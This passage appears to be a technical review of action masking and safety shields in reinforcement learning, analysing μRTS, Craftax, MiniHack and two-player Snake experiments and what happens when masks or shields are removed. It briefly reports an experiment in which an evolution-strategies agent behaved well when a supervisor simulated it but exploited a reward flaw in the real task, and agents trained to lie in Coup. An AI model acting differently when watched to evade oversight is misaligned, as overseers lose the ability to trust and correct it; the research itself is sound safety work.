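g_mask − g_naive = E[ Σ_t A_t · ∇B(s_t) / I(s_t) ]

Here g_mask and g_naive are the standard and naive gradients, A_t is the advantage at step t, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, and E is an average over episodes that the masked policy produces.

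The proof starts from the masked probability of an allowed action, π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / I(s), whose logarithm is log π(a | s) − log I(s). The gradient of the second term is −∇I(s) / I(s). Since I(s) + B(s) = 1, this equals ∇B(s) / I(s). Multiplying by the advantage and summing over the steps gives the theorem.

The naive gradient is therefore the standard gradient minus an extra term, which looks like the gradient of a penalty on the probability of blocked actions. The penalty's strength is A_t / I(s_t). According to the study, the naive method improves the masked policy while reducing the probability of blocked actions.

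However, this strength has the same sign as the advantage, so the changes cancel on average, as in the four-action example. In any given state, ∇B(s) / I(s) is the same for every allowed action and exact advantages average to zero, so the naive gradient equals the standard one on average.

The theorem is correct, but it does not explain why naive agents did better without the mask. Huang and Ontañón's experiments, which the 2023 study cites as its motivation, do not explain it either, because their paper has no removal test for naive agents. With the mask on, their naive agents earned returns of 59.6 on the 4 × 4 map, partly by crossing to the other side for more resources, and between 38.5 and 40 on the larger maps.

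Inaccurate advantages could upset the balance. If an agent's estimate of future return lags behind its improvement, its actions look better than average too often, and the naive gradient then lowers the scores of blocked actions. Both studies subtract each batch's average advantage from every advantage in it, which removes any overall bias of this kind. Particular states can still have a bias, but it could be in either direction.

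### How clipping can push blocked scores down

Another possible cause is PPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. The 2023 study doesn't offer this explanation. The analysis below is this report's own, based on the study's published formulas.

For each recorded action, PPO maximizes

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where r is the ratio and A the advantage. The clip function replaces r with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Both studies set ε to 0.2. As a result, an action with a positive advantage gives no gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and an action with a negative advantage gives none once its ratio falls below 0.8.

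In the standard and naive methods, the ratio is exactly 1 when training on a batch begins, so actions with positive and negative advantages both give gradients. The off-policy method compares unmasked probabilities with masked ones, so its ratio begins at I(s). If blocked actions hold more than 20% of the probability, I(s) is below 0.8, and only actions with positive advantages give a gradient.

The four-action example happens to fall on the right side of this limit. Each action has an unmasked probability of 0.25, and the mask blocks the third, so the off-policy ratio for an allowed action is 0.25 / 0.33 = 0.75. Suppose that the agent takes the first action and that its advantage is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The gradient for the blocked third score is then:

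| Method | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Off-policy | −0.19 | 0 | −0.09 |

Only the off-policy method lowers the blocked action's score on average. Each good result raises the probability of the action taken and lowers the probability of all the others, including the blocked one. Clipping prevents bad results from reversing this.

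This push can continue after the agent stops improving at the task. Advantage estimates are noisy, and both studies rescale them in every batch to a standard deviation of 1, so even a fully trained agent has many actions with positive estimates. These positive estimates keep lowering the scores of blocked actions in any state where those actions hold more than 20% of the probability.

Once the blocked actions hold less than 20% of the probability, actions with negative advantages affect the update again, but clipping still leaves more room for those with positive advantages. If I(s) is 0.9, the ratio of a bad action can fall by only 0.1 before it is clipped at 0.8, while that of a good action can rise by 0.3 before it is clipped at 1.2. The push away from blocked actions weakens gradually and should leave them with somewhat less than 20%. In μRTS, this limit applies to the whole order because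 the code multiplies the ratios of all eight parts.

The off-policy runs in the logs fit this prediction. Their 27 to 30 invalid selections are 14% to 15% of the 200 steps, if the mask also blocks busy units. The match could easily be a coincidence, since there are only four runs, all on one map.

The 2023 study also tracked the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For the off-policy method, it started high and fell during training. The divergence of the unmasked policy from the masked one equals −log I(s), so the fall means that blocked actions were losing probability, but it doesn't show that clipping was the cause.

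High divergence was also Huang and Ontañón's main objection to the naive method. The divergence was much larger than for any other method, and they warned that the policy was changing too drastically between updates. If their code compared new unmasked probabilities with stored masked ones, the divergence would have been high even before the first update, and their naive method would have been the same as the off-policy method. It is unclear from their description whether the code did this.

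### A weaker push from repeated updates

The naive method has no such imbalance at the start of a batch, so clipping alone does not explain its average of about 30 without the mask. But PPO updates the policy many times per batch, and the policy has already changed by the second update. According to the logs, the 2023 agents went through each batch of 2,048 steps 10 times in groups of 256, for a total of 80 updates.

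Importance sampling gives an unbiased result only if the policy that collects the data can take every action that the other policy might take. A masked policy can't. Blocked actions never appear in the data, so they add nothing to the total that training tries to increase, just as if each had an advantage of zero. Apart from clipping, both the off-policy and the naive method try to increase

Σ π(a | s) · A(s, a), summed over the allowed actions

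with a different fixed weight for each state. At the start of a batch, exact advantages make this sum zero. The allowed actions are then worth no more on average than the blocked ones, and training has no reason to shift probability between the two groups. After a few updates, the policy favors actions with positive advantages and the sum is above zero. The blocked actions are now worse than average, and further updates lower their scores.

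The effect is small. Suppose the first action in the four-action example has an advantage of +1, the second −1 and the fourth 0. After some updates, the first has a probability of 0.28 and the second 0.22, while the others stay at 0.25. The naive gradient for the blocked score is now −0.02. A single good or bad result moves that score up or down by 0.25, so random changes can easily hide the trend in a short run. The trend also fades once updates no longer shift the policy. This may be why the naive agents' returns without the mask ranged from 1.1 to 33 on the same map, while the off-policy agents all came within 0.3 of 40.

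The formulas are another reason to suspect clipping. The off-policy ratio is the naive ratio multiplied by the value of I(s) when the agent collected the batch. Without clipping, the only difference would be that the off-policy method gives less weight to states where blocked actions hold much of the probability, which would hardly help it lower the probability of blocked actions there. Its better results after mask removal must then come from clipping, the different entropy settings, or chance. On the largest map, where an untrained network gives valid squares well under 1% of the probability, the low weight could even slow the off-policy method down, and the naive method did better there.

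Researchers could test this by changing the clip range. With ε at 0.1, off-policy training should leave less than 10% of the probability on blocked actions, and with ε at 0.4 it could leave up to 40%. Without clipping, off-policy agents should do no better once the mask is removed than naive agents with the same entropy bonus.

Both methods would lower a blocked action's score whether the action was excellent or useless, because the agent never tries it.

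## Removal tests in Craftax and MiniHack, with measurements inside the network

The strategy-game studies counted the invalid actions that agents chose without their masks, but did not report how probable those actions were. Zabounidis and colleagues tracked such probabilities during training, along with the features the network uses to compute its scores. Their masks also cover the whole action, whereas the masks in μRTS covered mainly the choice of unit. Much of their theory concerns agents that never had a mask, because they wanted to explain why masks help, so their measurements on masked agents are more relevant to mask removal.

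### The games and the agents

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters on nine floors connected by ladders. Each achievement earns between 1 and 8 points the first time the player completes it in an episode. The score falls by 0.1 for each health point lost and rises by 0.1 for each one regained. The player can attempt any action at any step, but an action whose prerequisites aren't met does nothing and uses up the step.

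Craftax-Classic is a simpler version of Craftax with a single floor and 22 achievements worth 1 point each. In the third game, MiniHack Corridor-5, the agent crosses five rooms connected by corridors and earns 1 point for reaching a staircase.

| Game | Actions | Valid actions in a typical state | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax | 43 | 5–8 | 1 billion |
| Craftax-Classic | 17 | 5–8 | 1 billion |
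| MiniHack Corridor-5 | 11 | 3–5 | 200 million |

Zabounidis and colleagues wrote the masks by hand to match the rules of each game. They follow the "descend" action in Craftax most closely. It is valid only when the agent stands on a ladder leading down and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Most blocked actions would have no effect, but the Craftax masks also block moves into lava, which end the episode in Craftax-Classic.

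The experiments used three kinds of network, all trained with PPO. PPO-MLP has no memory, so it chooses each action from the current observation alone. PPO-RNN carries a memory from step to step in a recurrent layer. PPO-Hybrid, the largest, combines a transformer layer, which uses information from recent steps, with five state-space layers, which provide another kind of memory.

Each network was trained in four ways: without a mask, with a mask, and with a mask plus a classifier that learns to predict which actions are valid, with one of two loss functions. The results are averages over four seeds, with 10,240 test episodes per seed.

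### How training without a mask suppresses valid actions

Suppose an agent has to walk along a corridor to a staircase and then descend. Early in training, before it has ever reached the staircase, it wastes a turn whenever it tries to descend in the corridor, so training lowers the score of "descend" there. Because the staircase shares many features with the corridor, the score falls at the staircase too.

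The suppression theorem puts a limit on the action's probability at its first valid occurrence. Let a be an action that is invalid in every state the agent has visited, and let s* be an unvisited state where it is valid. All n actions start with equal scores, and each score is the product of fixed features and trainable weights. The theorem has two conditions:

- In every visited state, the invalid action is worth less than the best valid action by some positive margin.
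- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)] > 0. Here c(s) is the action's probability times the size of its (negative) advantage.

After T training steps, the theorem then gives

π_T(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K_T) / n

where K_T is the total amount by which training has lowered the action's score at s*. The drop in a single step is

κ = η · φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)]

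and K_T is the sum of these drops.

The proof relies on carry-over through shared features, which also occurs in masked training. If the action's advantage is negative in every visited state, each step lowers the action's score at s* by κ.

Score updates sum to zero across all actions, so the average score at s* never changes. The exponential function curves upward, so the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The softmax denominator therefore cannot fall below its starting value, which is n if all scores start at zero. Dividing the suppressed action's numerator, exp(−K_T), by this minimum gives the limit.

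### Two problems with the theorem

The proof assumes that an action worse than the best valid one has a negative advantage. This doesn't follow, because the policy's average value can be much lower than the value of the best action. The lemma meant to justify the assumption reverses an inequality.

For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to take each of three actions. One valid action is worth 1, the other is worth −4, and the invalid action is worth 0 because it does nothing. The invalid action is worse than the best valid one, as the theorem requires. But the policy's average value is −1, so the invalid action has an advantage of +1, and training raises its score.

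The theorem needs a stronger first condition, that the invalid action is worse than the policy's average in every visited state. The rest of the proof then works. This condition probably holds most of the time in Craftax once the agent has learned to use its turns well. It is less certain for an untrained agent, or in dangerous places where doing nothing is better than most of the agent's other options.

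The decline is also not necessarily exponential in the number of gradient steps, although Zabounidis and colleagues describe it that way in the abstract of the version published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. The formula is exponential in K_T, the accumulated drop, which need not grow steadily. Each drop κ is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so the drops shrink as the action becomes rarer.

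In the simplest case, all states have the same features, the advantage is constant and the softmax denominator stays fixed. If the first step lowers the score by 0.01, the probability after t steps is approximately its starting value divided by 1 + 0.01t. After 1,000 steps it has fallen by a factor of 11, whereas lowering the score by 0.01 at every step would have reduced it by a factor of about 22,000. Adam can make the decline faster because it enlarges updates when gradients are small. The theorem explains the direction of the change but doesn't guarantee exponential decay over time.

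### The claimed floor under an entropy bonus

The March 2026 version of the paper by Zabounidis and colleagues adds a lower limit for agents trained with an entropy bonus:

π(a | s*) ≥ exp( −r_max / (β(1 − γ)) )

Here β is the coefficient of the bonus, r_max is the largest possible reward, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. In this argument, the bonus raises a rare action's score more strongly, relative to its probability, as the action becomes rarer. The advantage has a fixed maximum size, so the bonus must outweigh it once the action is rare enough.

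The argument applies the entropy bonus at s*, a state it assumes the agent has never visited. The training code computes entropy only for states in its batches, so no bonus is applied at s* to stop the decline.

The bonus could still help indirectly, because it resists the fall of the invalid action's logit in the visited states, and the shared weights carry this effect to s*. But the logit can fall further at s* than in the visited states. If the feature vector at s* points in the same direction as that of a visited state but is twice as long, a drop of 5 in the visited state becomes a drop of 10 at s*.

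In the later abstract, Zabounidis and colleagues instead call the entropy bonus "reactive rather than preventive". By their account, the bonus has no direct effect in states the agent has not yet reached. It starts to resist the decline only once the agent reaches the state and the action is already rare enough.

Even if the earlier lower limit on an action's probability had been proved correctly, it would have offered no practical protection. The PPO-Hybrid agents used β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999. With these values and a largest reward of only 1, the limit would be e^−500,000, a decimal with more than 200,000 zeros after the point, so an agent would never sample an action with that probability.

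### The measured fall and recovery of "descend"

Zabounidis and colleagues found that in unmasked PPO-Hybrid agents, the probability of "descend" in states where it is valid fell from 1/43 (about 0.023) to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, or 5% of the training run. In Corridor-5, the probability of opening a door where that was possible fell from about 0.09 to below 0.001.

When the probability of "descend" falls from 0.023 to 0.0001, its score drops by about 5.4 relative to the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Part of that relative drop may come from a rise in the scores of other actions. For example, if an agent on a ladder gave 99% of its probability to a single other action, the remaining 42 would average only 0.00024 each. The agent had therefore become very unlikely to descend, but the measurement doesn't show how much of the change came from failed attempts to descend elsewhere.

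Another, weaker piece of evidence offered for suppression is that unmasked agents in Craftax chose valid actions on fewer than 15% of their turns early in training. Only 12% to 19% of actions are valid in a typical Craftax state, so an untrained agent choosing at random would do about as well.

The suppression was also temporary. The probability of "Descend" stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, which kept the agents out of the deeper floors. In a closely related run, which had no mask but trained a validity classifier, the probability rose above 0.1 between about 125 and 150 million frames. By the end of training, unmasked PPO-Hybrid agents earned 43.9 in Craftax, compared with 45.6 for masked agents, and 19.2 in Craftax-Classic, compared with 18.9 for masked agents.

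In Corridor-5, the delay took up a larger part of training. Unmasked PPO-Hybrid agents needed 84% of their frames to reach a return of 1.0, while masked agents needed 63%. Training without a mask takes longer and, in Craftax, lowers the score by a few points, but the agents still eventually learn the actions they need.

### What the mask hides

Masked agents have the opposite problem. Zabounidis and colleagues found that these agents gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it is invalid. In states where it is valid, the probability never collapsed and was mostly between 0.5 and 1.

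These must be unmasked probabilities, since the mask would have made them zero. They are 13 to 21 times as high as the 0.023 that the untrained network gave the action. Training had raised the score of "descend" when the agent stood on a ladder, and the increase carried over to places without one. The mask kept this from affecting the agent's behavior. Without it, the agent would have tried to descend on roughly a third to a half of its turns in those states.

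This probability is the most direct measurement of what a removed mask exposes, because it shows what the policy would choose before the consequences play a part. Return also depends on how much harm a wasted turn does, how long an episode lasts and whether monsters attack in the meantime. The probability was measured while the agent played with its mask on, so it describes the states that a competent agent visits, which may differ from the ones it would reach after losing many turns.

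The measurement covers only one action, in one type of network, during the first 200 million frames. The total probability of all invalid actions would be more useful, but the paper does not report it for masked agents. If "descend" were the only inflated action, an agent without its mask would still spend at least half its turns on valid actions. But Craftax has many other actions that are rarely available and usually worth taking when they are, such as making a better pickaxe or spending an experience point, and their scores could also be inflated in states where they are invalid.

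The carry-over was so strong because the network's features were similar whether or not an action was valid. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the correlation between the network's activations in states where an action was valid and in states where it was not. In masked agents, the correlation stayed between about 0.8 and 1 throughout training, though for "descend" it was 0.75 to 0.85 early in training. With features this similar, the last layer could not easily give the action a high score where it was valid and a low score where it was not.

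In agents without a mask, the correlation for "descend" fell to about 0.3. Zabounidis and colleagues regard this as a by-product of the policy's collapse. The run with a classifier suggests another explanation, because the correlation fell from about 0.75 to 0.3 while the probability of descending was recovering. An agent that has started to use ladders, but still wastes a turn whenever it tries to descend elsewhere, has an incentive to tell the two situations apart. The classifier gave the network the same incentive, so this run cannot separate the two influences.

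*Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, by Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues, also found that masked agents rely less on information about validity, though in a different task. The agents were trained to assign computing tasks from vehicles to roadside servers. One group had a mask that blocked servers without enough capacity, and the other received a penalty for choosing them. Both groups had the same networks, rewards for valid choices and training settings, with five seeds each.

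They then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output. Inputs that determine whether a server is allowed, such as its free memory, accounted for 52% of the total contribution in masked agents and 60% in penalty agents. The difference is modest compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 6 and 3 percentage points). It also depends on how the researchers classified the inputs, since they counted a server's ID number as information about validity.

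The masked agents of Sayegh and colleagues earned more reward under familiar conditions, about 280 compared with 240 to 250. When the number of servers or vehicles exceeded the training range, the share of tasks they placed fell more steeply than the penalty agents' share. The study did not test mask removal, and the paper does not explain how a network with fixed inputs and outputs handled additional servers. The results support the finding that masked networks learn less about what makes an action valid, but add little about what those networks would do without the mask.

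### The collapse without true masks

Zabounidis and colleagues also tested trained agents without the true masks. The table gives the returns of agents that had trained with a mask and without a classifier:

| Network | Craftax, true mask | Craftax, no true mask | Classic, true mask | Classic, no true mask | Corridor-5, true mask | Corridor-5, no true mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-MLP | 30.4 | −0.9 | 19.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
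| PPO-RNN | 38.3 | −0.9 | 20.4 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| PPO-Hybrid | 45.6 | −0.9 | 18.9 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

An agent in Craftax gets a return of −0.9 if it completes no achievements and loses nine more health points than it regains. A single basic achievement would raise that episode's return to 0.1. If every episode ended with a net loss of nine health points, an average that rounds to −0.9 would allow at most about one basic achievement per 20 episodes. The agents did practically nothing useful, and the results hardly varied between seeds.

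The failure is more complete than the figures for "descend" would suggest. Removing a mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the allowed actions, so an agent that wastes half its turns should act much as usual, but at half speed. A series of failed actions, which did not occur in training, might disrupt networks with memory, but PPO-MLP has no memory and also collapsed.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent needs ten valid actions to complete its first achievement and survives for 300 steps if it does nothing useful. To fail in 95% of episodes, it would have to choose a valid action on fewer than 2% of its turns. An agent choosing at random would do so on 12% to 19% of turns. Masked training could make an agent that much worse than random if several blocked actions had very high scores at the start of an episode. Alternatively, the test may not have been a plain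 removal of the mask.

The description of the test doesn't make clear whether the masked-only agents were simply sampled without a mask. The results come from a column for "predicted" masks, in which a classifier decides which actions are valid and the policy chooses among those, but masked-only agents had no trained classifier. In an appendix, Zabounidis and colleagues write that such an agent collapses "because it lacks a classification head". That would be a strange explanation if the agents were sampled without a mask, which doesn't require a classifier.

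If the code used an untrained classifier, the mask would have been essentially arbitrary. It might have blocked movement or wood gathering in nearly every state, and the agent could have failed even with a reasonably good unmasked policy. If the classifier rejected every action, the formula for the predicted policy would divide zero by zero, and the result would depend on how the code handled that case. A character that stood still until it died would probably also earn about −0.9.

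Some evidence points to plain sampling. Agents trained without a mask also had no classifier, and their results in the two columns are identical to the last decimal in every game. The researchers apparently ran those agents without any mask and entered the same number twice. If the code treated every agent without a classifier this way, the masked-only agents also chose from all their actions. The appendix includes the code that computes the true masks but not the evaluation code, and the paper does not link to a public copy.

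The Corridor-5 results are also ambiguous because the game, by default, subtracts 0.01 for each invalid action that does not use up a turn, although the researchers could switch this penalty off. Without the penalty, a return of 0.3 means that the agent reached the staircase in 30% of episodes, which would be a serious failure. With it, the agent could get the same return by reaching the staircase every time but making 70 invalid attempts on the way, which would be mostly an inconvenience.

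The collapse therefore shows that these agents could not be used without modification after the true masks were removed. The probability of 0.3 to 0.5 for "descend" is stronger evidence about the unmasked policy itself. A clearer test would run each masked agent with no mask at all and count its valid choices, achievements and deaths, then repeat the test with an untrained classifier.

### Replacing the mask with a learned one

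As a remedy, Zabounidis and colleagues propose training the network to predict the mask. They add a small output for each action that uses the shared features to estimate the probability that the action is valid. These outputs are trained to match the true masks. When the true masks are unavailable, the program blocks every action whose estimate is 0.5 or lower, and the policy chooses from the rest.

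The total loss is the ordinary PPO loss plus λ times the classification loss, with λ = 10. Because the classifier uses the same features as the policy, training it also changes the policy's inputs. The correlation between features in valid and invalid states fell to about 0.4, though for "descend" it was still 0.65 to 0.7 early in training.

Most actions are invalid in any state, so a classifier could reach 81% to 88% accuracy in Craftax by rejecting everything. The simpler of the two loss functions, focal loss, deals with this by giving less weight to easy cases. If the classifier assigns a probability p to the correct answer, the loss for that action is

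−(1 − p)² · log p

An answer with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, while one with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25.

Focal loss treats all actions alike, even though some errors have no effect on behavior. Blocking a valid action that the agent would almost never choose costs nothing, but blocking its favorite action can ruin the episode. The second loss function multiplies each term by a further weight based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

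w_a = π(a | s) · | log π_true(a | s) − log π_pred(a | s) |

Here π_true is the policy with the true mask and π_pred is the policy with the predicted mask. The code then scales the weights to sum to one in each state. In this calculation, it gives blocked actions a score of −20 instead of minus infinity to avoid infinite values.

Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks an action with probability 0.5. The two log-probabilities differ by roughly 20, so the weight before scaling is about 10. For an action with probability 0.001, the same mistake has a weight of about 0.02.

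The weight on the opposite mistake, wrongly allowing an invalid action, depends on what the first factor, π(a | s), means. Elsewhere in the paper this symbol stands for the unmasked policy. If it does here too, wrongly allowing "descend" when the network gives it a probability of 0.4 has a weight of about 8, and the classifier learns to block the invalid actions that the unmasked policy is likely to choose. If the code used the masked probability instead, that mistake would have almost no weight.

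The returns in Craftax show a clear advantage for the weighted loss when agents use predicted masks:

| Training | Masks in the test | PPO-MLP | PPO-RNN | PPO-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | none | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Mask and focal loss | true | 24.6 | 39.2 | 45.0 |
| Mask and focal loss | predicted | 13.7 | 27.5 | 21.2 |
| Mask and KL-weighted loss | true | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |
| Mask and KL-weighted loss | predicted | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |

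Agents that earned a return of 48.8 with true masks earned 43.2 without them, a loss of 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a loss of 2% because they compare the 43.2 with the 43.9 that PPO-Hybrid agents earned after training without a mask.

They also conclude that the classifier improves the agent even when true masks remain available. This holds for PPO-Hybrid in Craftax, where the return rose from 45.6 to 48.8. The other two networks did slightly worse there with the KL-weighted classifier than with a mask alone, so the benefit may depend on the network.

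Predicted masks can be unsafe even when the classifiers are highly accurate. The classifiers reached 99% accuracy, but each makes 43 predictions per state in Craftax, so if errors were independent, about 35% of states would contain at least one. Many of these errors would be harmless in Craftax, since most invalid actions only waste a turn. Where there is lava or a decision can't be reversed, a single error could matter more than it would appear from the average return.

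Training without a mask is a serious alternative when developers know in advance that the true masks will be removed. It gave equal or slightly better returns with two of the three networks in Craftax and needs no classifier. The masked agents learned faster early on, but in a separate comparison, agents trained with a classifier and no mask caught up by 400 million frames. Access to true masks during training did not produce a better classifier either. With a learned mask, however, people can inspect the predictions and correct particular mistakes before or during use.

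The method replaces the true mask with a predicted one and does not teach the policy to act without a mask. Unlike the extra loss that Lassoued and colleagues proposed for job scheduling, the classifier's loss does not directly lower the scores of invalid actions. It can affect those scores only through the shared features. Early in training, agents with a classifier gave "descend" a lower probability in invalid states than agents with a mask alone, which suggests that the policy itself had improved somewhat. The published returns do not show how much, because Zabounidis and colleagues do not report a test of these agents with both masks removed.

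## Safety shields switched off after training

In the games described so far, an agent without its mask mostly wasted turns. A safety shield instead blocks actions that would take effect and cause harm, such as driving a car into a wall. Tests without the shield therefore need to record accidents as well as return.

### How a shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. The shield is a program, separate from the agent's network, that checks each action against a formal safety rule. Engineers compute it before training from the rule and a simplified model of the environment, treating safety as a game against a worst-case environment. The shield allows every action after which the agent can still keep to the rule, whatever happens next, and blocks all others.

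One example is a water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 liters per second and must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve once the level is above 93 liters.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, so it is an action mask. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present software that offers both kinds. The preemptive kind needs a training algorithm that accepts masks. The post-posed kind works with any algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that its corrections can bias what the agent learns.

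The bias depends on what the training code records when the shield steps in:

| Design | What the agent learns about the unsafe action |
|---|---|
| The shield hides unsafe actions | nothing |
| The shield replaces the action, and the code records only the replacement | nothing |
| The shield replaces the action, and the code penalizes the original choice | that choosing it costs a fixed or calculated penalty |
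| The shield replaces the action, and the code credits the result to the original choice | that it works as well as the replacement |

Alshiekh and colleagues discuss either penalizing an unsafe choice that the shield overrides or giving that choice full credit. They conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions. With full credit, the policy is likely to include unsafe actions, because the agent never has to learn to avoid them.

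The problem with full credit follows from a short calculation. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, study safety filters, which do a similar job to shields in robotics. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the agent chooses a in state s. The reward and the next state depend only on φ(s, a), so

Q(s, a) = Q(s, φ(s, a))

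where Q(s, a) is the value of an action, the return that the agent can expect after choosing it. An unsafe choice has exactly the same value as its safe replacement, and training gives the agent no reason to prefer the safe one. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained to the optimum in this way performs as well as the best safe policy, but only if it keeps the same filter. Without the filter, that agent could do harm in any state where the filter used to correct it.

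Switching off a shield can also make the allowed actions dangerous. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′), summed over the next states s′

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of an accident that any policy could achieve from there. An action therefore counts as safe if a careful agent could carry on safely. While the shield is on, it makes the agent careful.

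Suppose a path runs along a cliff for ten steps, and the shield blocks any step over the edge. The shield always allows steps along the path, which have zero risk. If the unmasked policy has a 5% chance of stepping over the edge at each step, an agent without the shield falls on about 40% of its trips. The path seemed safe in training, so the agent may have learned to prefer it to a longer route inland.

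### Values that experience never corrects

The policy-gradient agents in μRTS learned scores that matter only in relation to one another. Value-learning agents instead learn to predict the return of each action and usually take the one with the highest prediction. In Q-learning, the most common method of this kind, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′ makes the update

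Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

where η is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the actions b.

This update adjusts only the action that the agent took. If the agent stores its values in a table, a blocked action keeps its starting value, which is often zero. Suppose the allowed actions in some state are worth 60 and 40. The blocked action looks worse than both, so the agent won't choose it after the shield is removed. But if the allowed actions are worth −5 and −20, the blocked action looks best. An agent trained without a shield would try it, crash and lower its value, but the shield prevents that attempt, so the value stays at zero.

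In deep Q-learning, a neural network predicts the values, so what it learns in one state carries over to similar states, as it does with scores in policy-gradient training. A left turn that usually leads to a reward tends to have a high value even at a junction where another vehicle is in the way. If the shield blocks the turn there, the network never trains on a crash that would lower that value.

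The error can also spread to other actions. If the maximum in the update includes blocked actions, an inflated value for a blocked action raises the values of the actions that lead to the state where it is blocked.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, identify a condition under which Q-learning avoids these errors. They analyze training in which the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose, and the agent learns from the executed action. They prove that Q-learning then converges to the correct values for the unmodified environment, as long as the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often. Such an agent would act as if the shield had never existed. A strict shield breaks this condition because the agent never takes the blocked actions. A shield that sometimes lets them through can satisfy it, but this allows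 accidents.

Evolution strategies, by contrast, which test whole policies and favor those with the highest return, adapt fully to the modifications. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and stopped the agent in the real task if the simulation showed it exploiting a flaw in the reward. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. The Q-learning agents tried to exploit it in both, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Correct value estimates therefore don't make an agent safe if the reward itself favors the harmful action.

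An agent can also learn what a behavior is worth before anyone suppresses it. In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) trained agents to play the bluffing game Coup and split the value of each action into four parts, including the value of lying. After training, they could suppress lying by giving that part a weight of zero or less. If the weight later returns to normal, the agent can draw on its experience of lying, which an agent would lack if a shield had always stopped it from lying.

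### Shields in two-player Snake

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested value-learning agents in a two-player version of the video game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own color first or by cutting off the other snake.

The agent picks a direction at each crossing. For every direction, the shield calculates the probability of a collision in the near future, assuming the agent plays as safely as possible from then on. It blocks directions whose probability is above a threshold. If this would block every direction, it allows only the safest.

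Könighofer and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps in four ways: without a shield, with a shield that only blocks directions (threshold 1%), and with two "informed" shields (thresholds 1% and 50%). The informed shields also assign a reward of −100 to every direction they block, the same as for losing the game. The agent uses this penalty to update the values of the blocked directions without moving in them.

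They ran the experiment with two sets of rewards, one of which encouraged the agent to take risks by cutting off its opponent. Its rewards were 10 for an apple, 100 for a win, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss. After training, each of these agents played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield:

| Training | Wins without shield | Return without shield | Wins with shield | Return with shield |
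|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.1 | 913 | 96.0 |
| Shield that only blocks | 698 | 39.1 | 906 | 93.3 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 60.3 | 919 | 97.5 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 45.1 | 925 | 96.9 |

With the shield on, all four agents performed about equally well. Without it, the agent that had trained without a shield won the most games. The shielded agents had all earned more than this agent during training, when the shield was protecting them from collisions, so their training results did not show that they would do worse without it.

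Könighofer and colleagues show the number of collisions only in graphs, but the number of wins allows a rough estimate. With the shield on, no agent lost through a collision, so the agents failed to win mainly because the opponent finished its apples first. With the shield off, the agent trained without one won 43 fewer games, the agent trained with the blocking shield won 208 fewer, and the two agents trained with informed shields won 143 and 184 fewer. Collisions probably account for most of these decreases.

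The graphs show the same pattern for the more cautious agent, which earned a reward of 30 for an apple and nothing extra for cutting off its opponent. Every 10,000 training steps, Könighofer and colleagues paused training and ran the current policy for 1,000 games without a shield. The agent that trained unshielded had the fewest collisions. The strict informed shield clearly reduced collisions compared with the blocking shield, but the informed shield with the 50% threshold did not.

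The penalized agents collided more often than the one without a shield. It is surprising that the penalties didn't help more, because a direction with a 2% risk of collision receives the same −100 as a certain loss, which should make the agent too cautious. The penalty could even lower the value of the same turn in states where it is safe, much as failed attempts suppressed useful actions in Craftax.

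Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. A shielded agent receives it for a turn that could lead to a collision several moves later, while an unshielded agent receives its negative reward when it crashes. This may make the connection between the penalty and the danger harder for the network to learn.

Lack of practice probably also matters. An agent trained with a strict shield rarely comes close to a collision and never has to avoid one without the shield's help. Once the shield is off, one wrong turn can put the agent in a position where its training gives it little basis for choosing an action. An agent trained without a shield has been in such positions many times.

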